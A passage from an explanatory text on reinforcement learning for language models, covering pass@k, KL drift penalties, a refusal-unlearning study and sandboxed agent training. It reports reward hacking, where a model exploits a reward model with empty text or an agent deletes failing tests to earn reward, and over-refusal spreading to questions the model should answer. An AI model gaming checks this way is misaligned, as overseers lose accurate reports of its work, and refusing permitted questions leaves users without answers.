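Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the supervised stage. That cannot be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall in a model that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, whereas in Yue and colleagues' study the starting models often caught up with the reinforcement-trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

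The variety of the examples also matters. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, supervised training alone beat direct reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. It also did better on harder problems, but that advantage disappeared when they added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and other reasoning text to the pretraining data. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's long solutions solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts they tested.

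Cai and colleagues use a few examples where reinforcement learning has least to work with. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model attempts each problem up to 256 times, which separates easy problems from those it solves rarely or never.
2. A teacher supplies worked solutions for 10 problems that the model solves only rarely and 10 that lie just beyond its reach. The model copies these solutions.
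3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still gives some rewards.

After three rounds, average pass@256 across five starting models was 9.8 percentage points higher than before training, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied the missing ideas, so the gain does not show that reinforcement learning could have produced them without the teacher.

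### What a drift penalty keeps

Many training methods subtract a penalty when the model moves away from a reference model, which is usually the starting model. The learner then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

where KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log[π(y)/π_start(y)] over the responses y that the learner writes. The policy that maximises this expression gives each response a probability proportional to

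π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

This is Boltzmann exploration with the starting model's probabilities as extra weights and β as the temperature. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best policy under the penalty is then correct 6.9% of the time with β = 0.5 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1.

The penalty mainly protects against errors in the reward. A reward model trained on human preferences may give high scores to some strange or empty text, and a learner that maximises the score will tend to find it. The penalty discourages such text if the starting model would almost never write it. DeepSeek also limited this risk by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them. Yuan and colleagues set the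 penalty to zero, since a model cannot exploit a program that checks mathematical answers in the same way.

The penalty preserves any habit of the starting model, good or bad, that does not affect the reward. If the starting model adds an insulting remark to 5% of its correct answers and the checker scores only the result, the best policy still adds one to 5% of its correct answers.

The KL penalty is also poor at preserving rare solutions. Dropping a response that the starting model gives 1% of the time adds only about 0.01 to the KL divergence, while giving that response every time adds 4.6. The penalty therefore discourages new behaviour far more than forgetting. Yue and colleagues tested a penalty with β = 0.001 and found about the same pass@1 as without it, but a much lower pass@128. The asymmetry helps explain why the penalty did not preserve the rare solutions, but not why pass@128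 was lower than without a penalty.

For R1-Zero and the first reinforcement stage of R1, DeepSeek used the same β but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. With these updates, the penalty slows the model's drift but does not limit how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

### Refusals that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a refusal only if the model sometimes refuses, so safe behaviour needs a starting point too. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to stop answering questions about a chosen subject, such as the writer Stephen King, while still answering similar questions about others. The model first copied refusals to a small set of questions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for refusing questions about the chosen subject and for answering the similar ones.

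The forget score measures how closely the answers matched the information the model was supposed to withhold, so lower is better. The retain score measures how well the model still answered questions about related subjects.

| Version | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Copied refusals only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71.4 | 85.2 |
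| Instruction to forget, then reinforcement learning | 44.2 | 65.5 |
| Both stages | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| Both stages, without the similar questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

Without the copied refusals, the model remained almost as willing to answer as before. Zhang, Jin and colleagues explain that pretrained models rarely refuse unprompted, so the rewards were all negative. Their formula, however, gives half the reward to any response that names the subject. Even so, if every answer in a group names the subject and none refuses, all earn the same reward, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

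The last row shows the opposite danger, a model that refuses far too often. Its copied refusals spread to similar questions that it should have answered, and it received no rewards for answering them. The drift penalty added to the problem because its reference was the refusal-trained model. The penalty preserved the ability to refuse, but correcting the excess required rewards for answering the similar questions. The test covers knowledge about particular subjects, so it is weaker evidence about refusals of dangerous requests.

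### Dangerous actions for an agent with tools

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no damage during training, but an *agent*, a model that can use tools, may run commands, change files, send messages or spend money. An action is dangerous if it causes serious harm or if nobody can undo it, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a password. The danger depends on the state as well as the command, since the same deletion may be harmless in a temporary folder.

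Pretraining and a cold start make destructive commands much rarer than they would be with random typing, but training involves many attempts. If one command in 10,000 is destructive and each attempt takes 50 commands, then 100,000 attempts include about 500 destructive commands.

Designers can limit the harm by training the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed copy of a computer system with invented data and no access to real accounts. After each attempt, a program restores the original copy. Most guarantees for exploration require mistakes to be recoverable, and the sandbox makes them recoverable even if the agent knows nothing about danger. This works only if the agent cannot reach anything outside the sandbox.

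An agent trained in a sandbox learns to be careful only if the checker penalises damage there. Suppose the agent has to repair a program and deletes the tests that the program fails. If the checker then finds no failed tests and gives a reward of 1, training makes the deletion more likely, and the agent may do the same on a real system. With a penalty for damage, the agent can try harmful actions that a safe teacher would never demonstrate and learn to avoid them.
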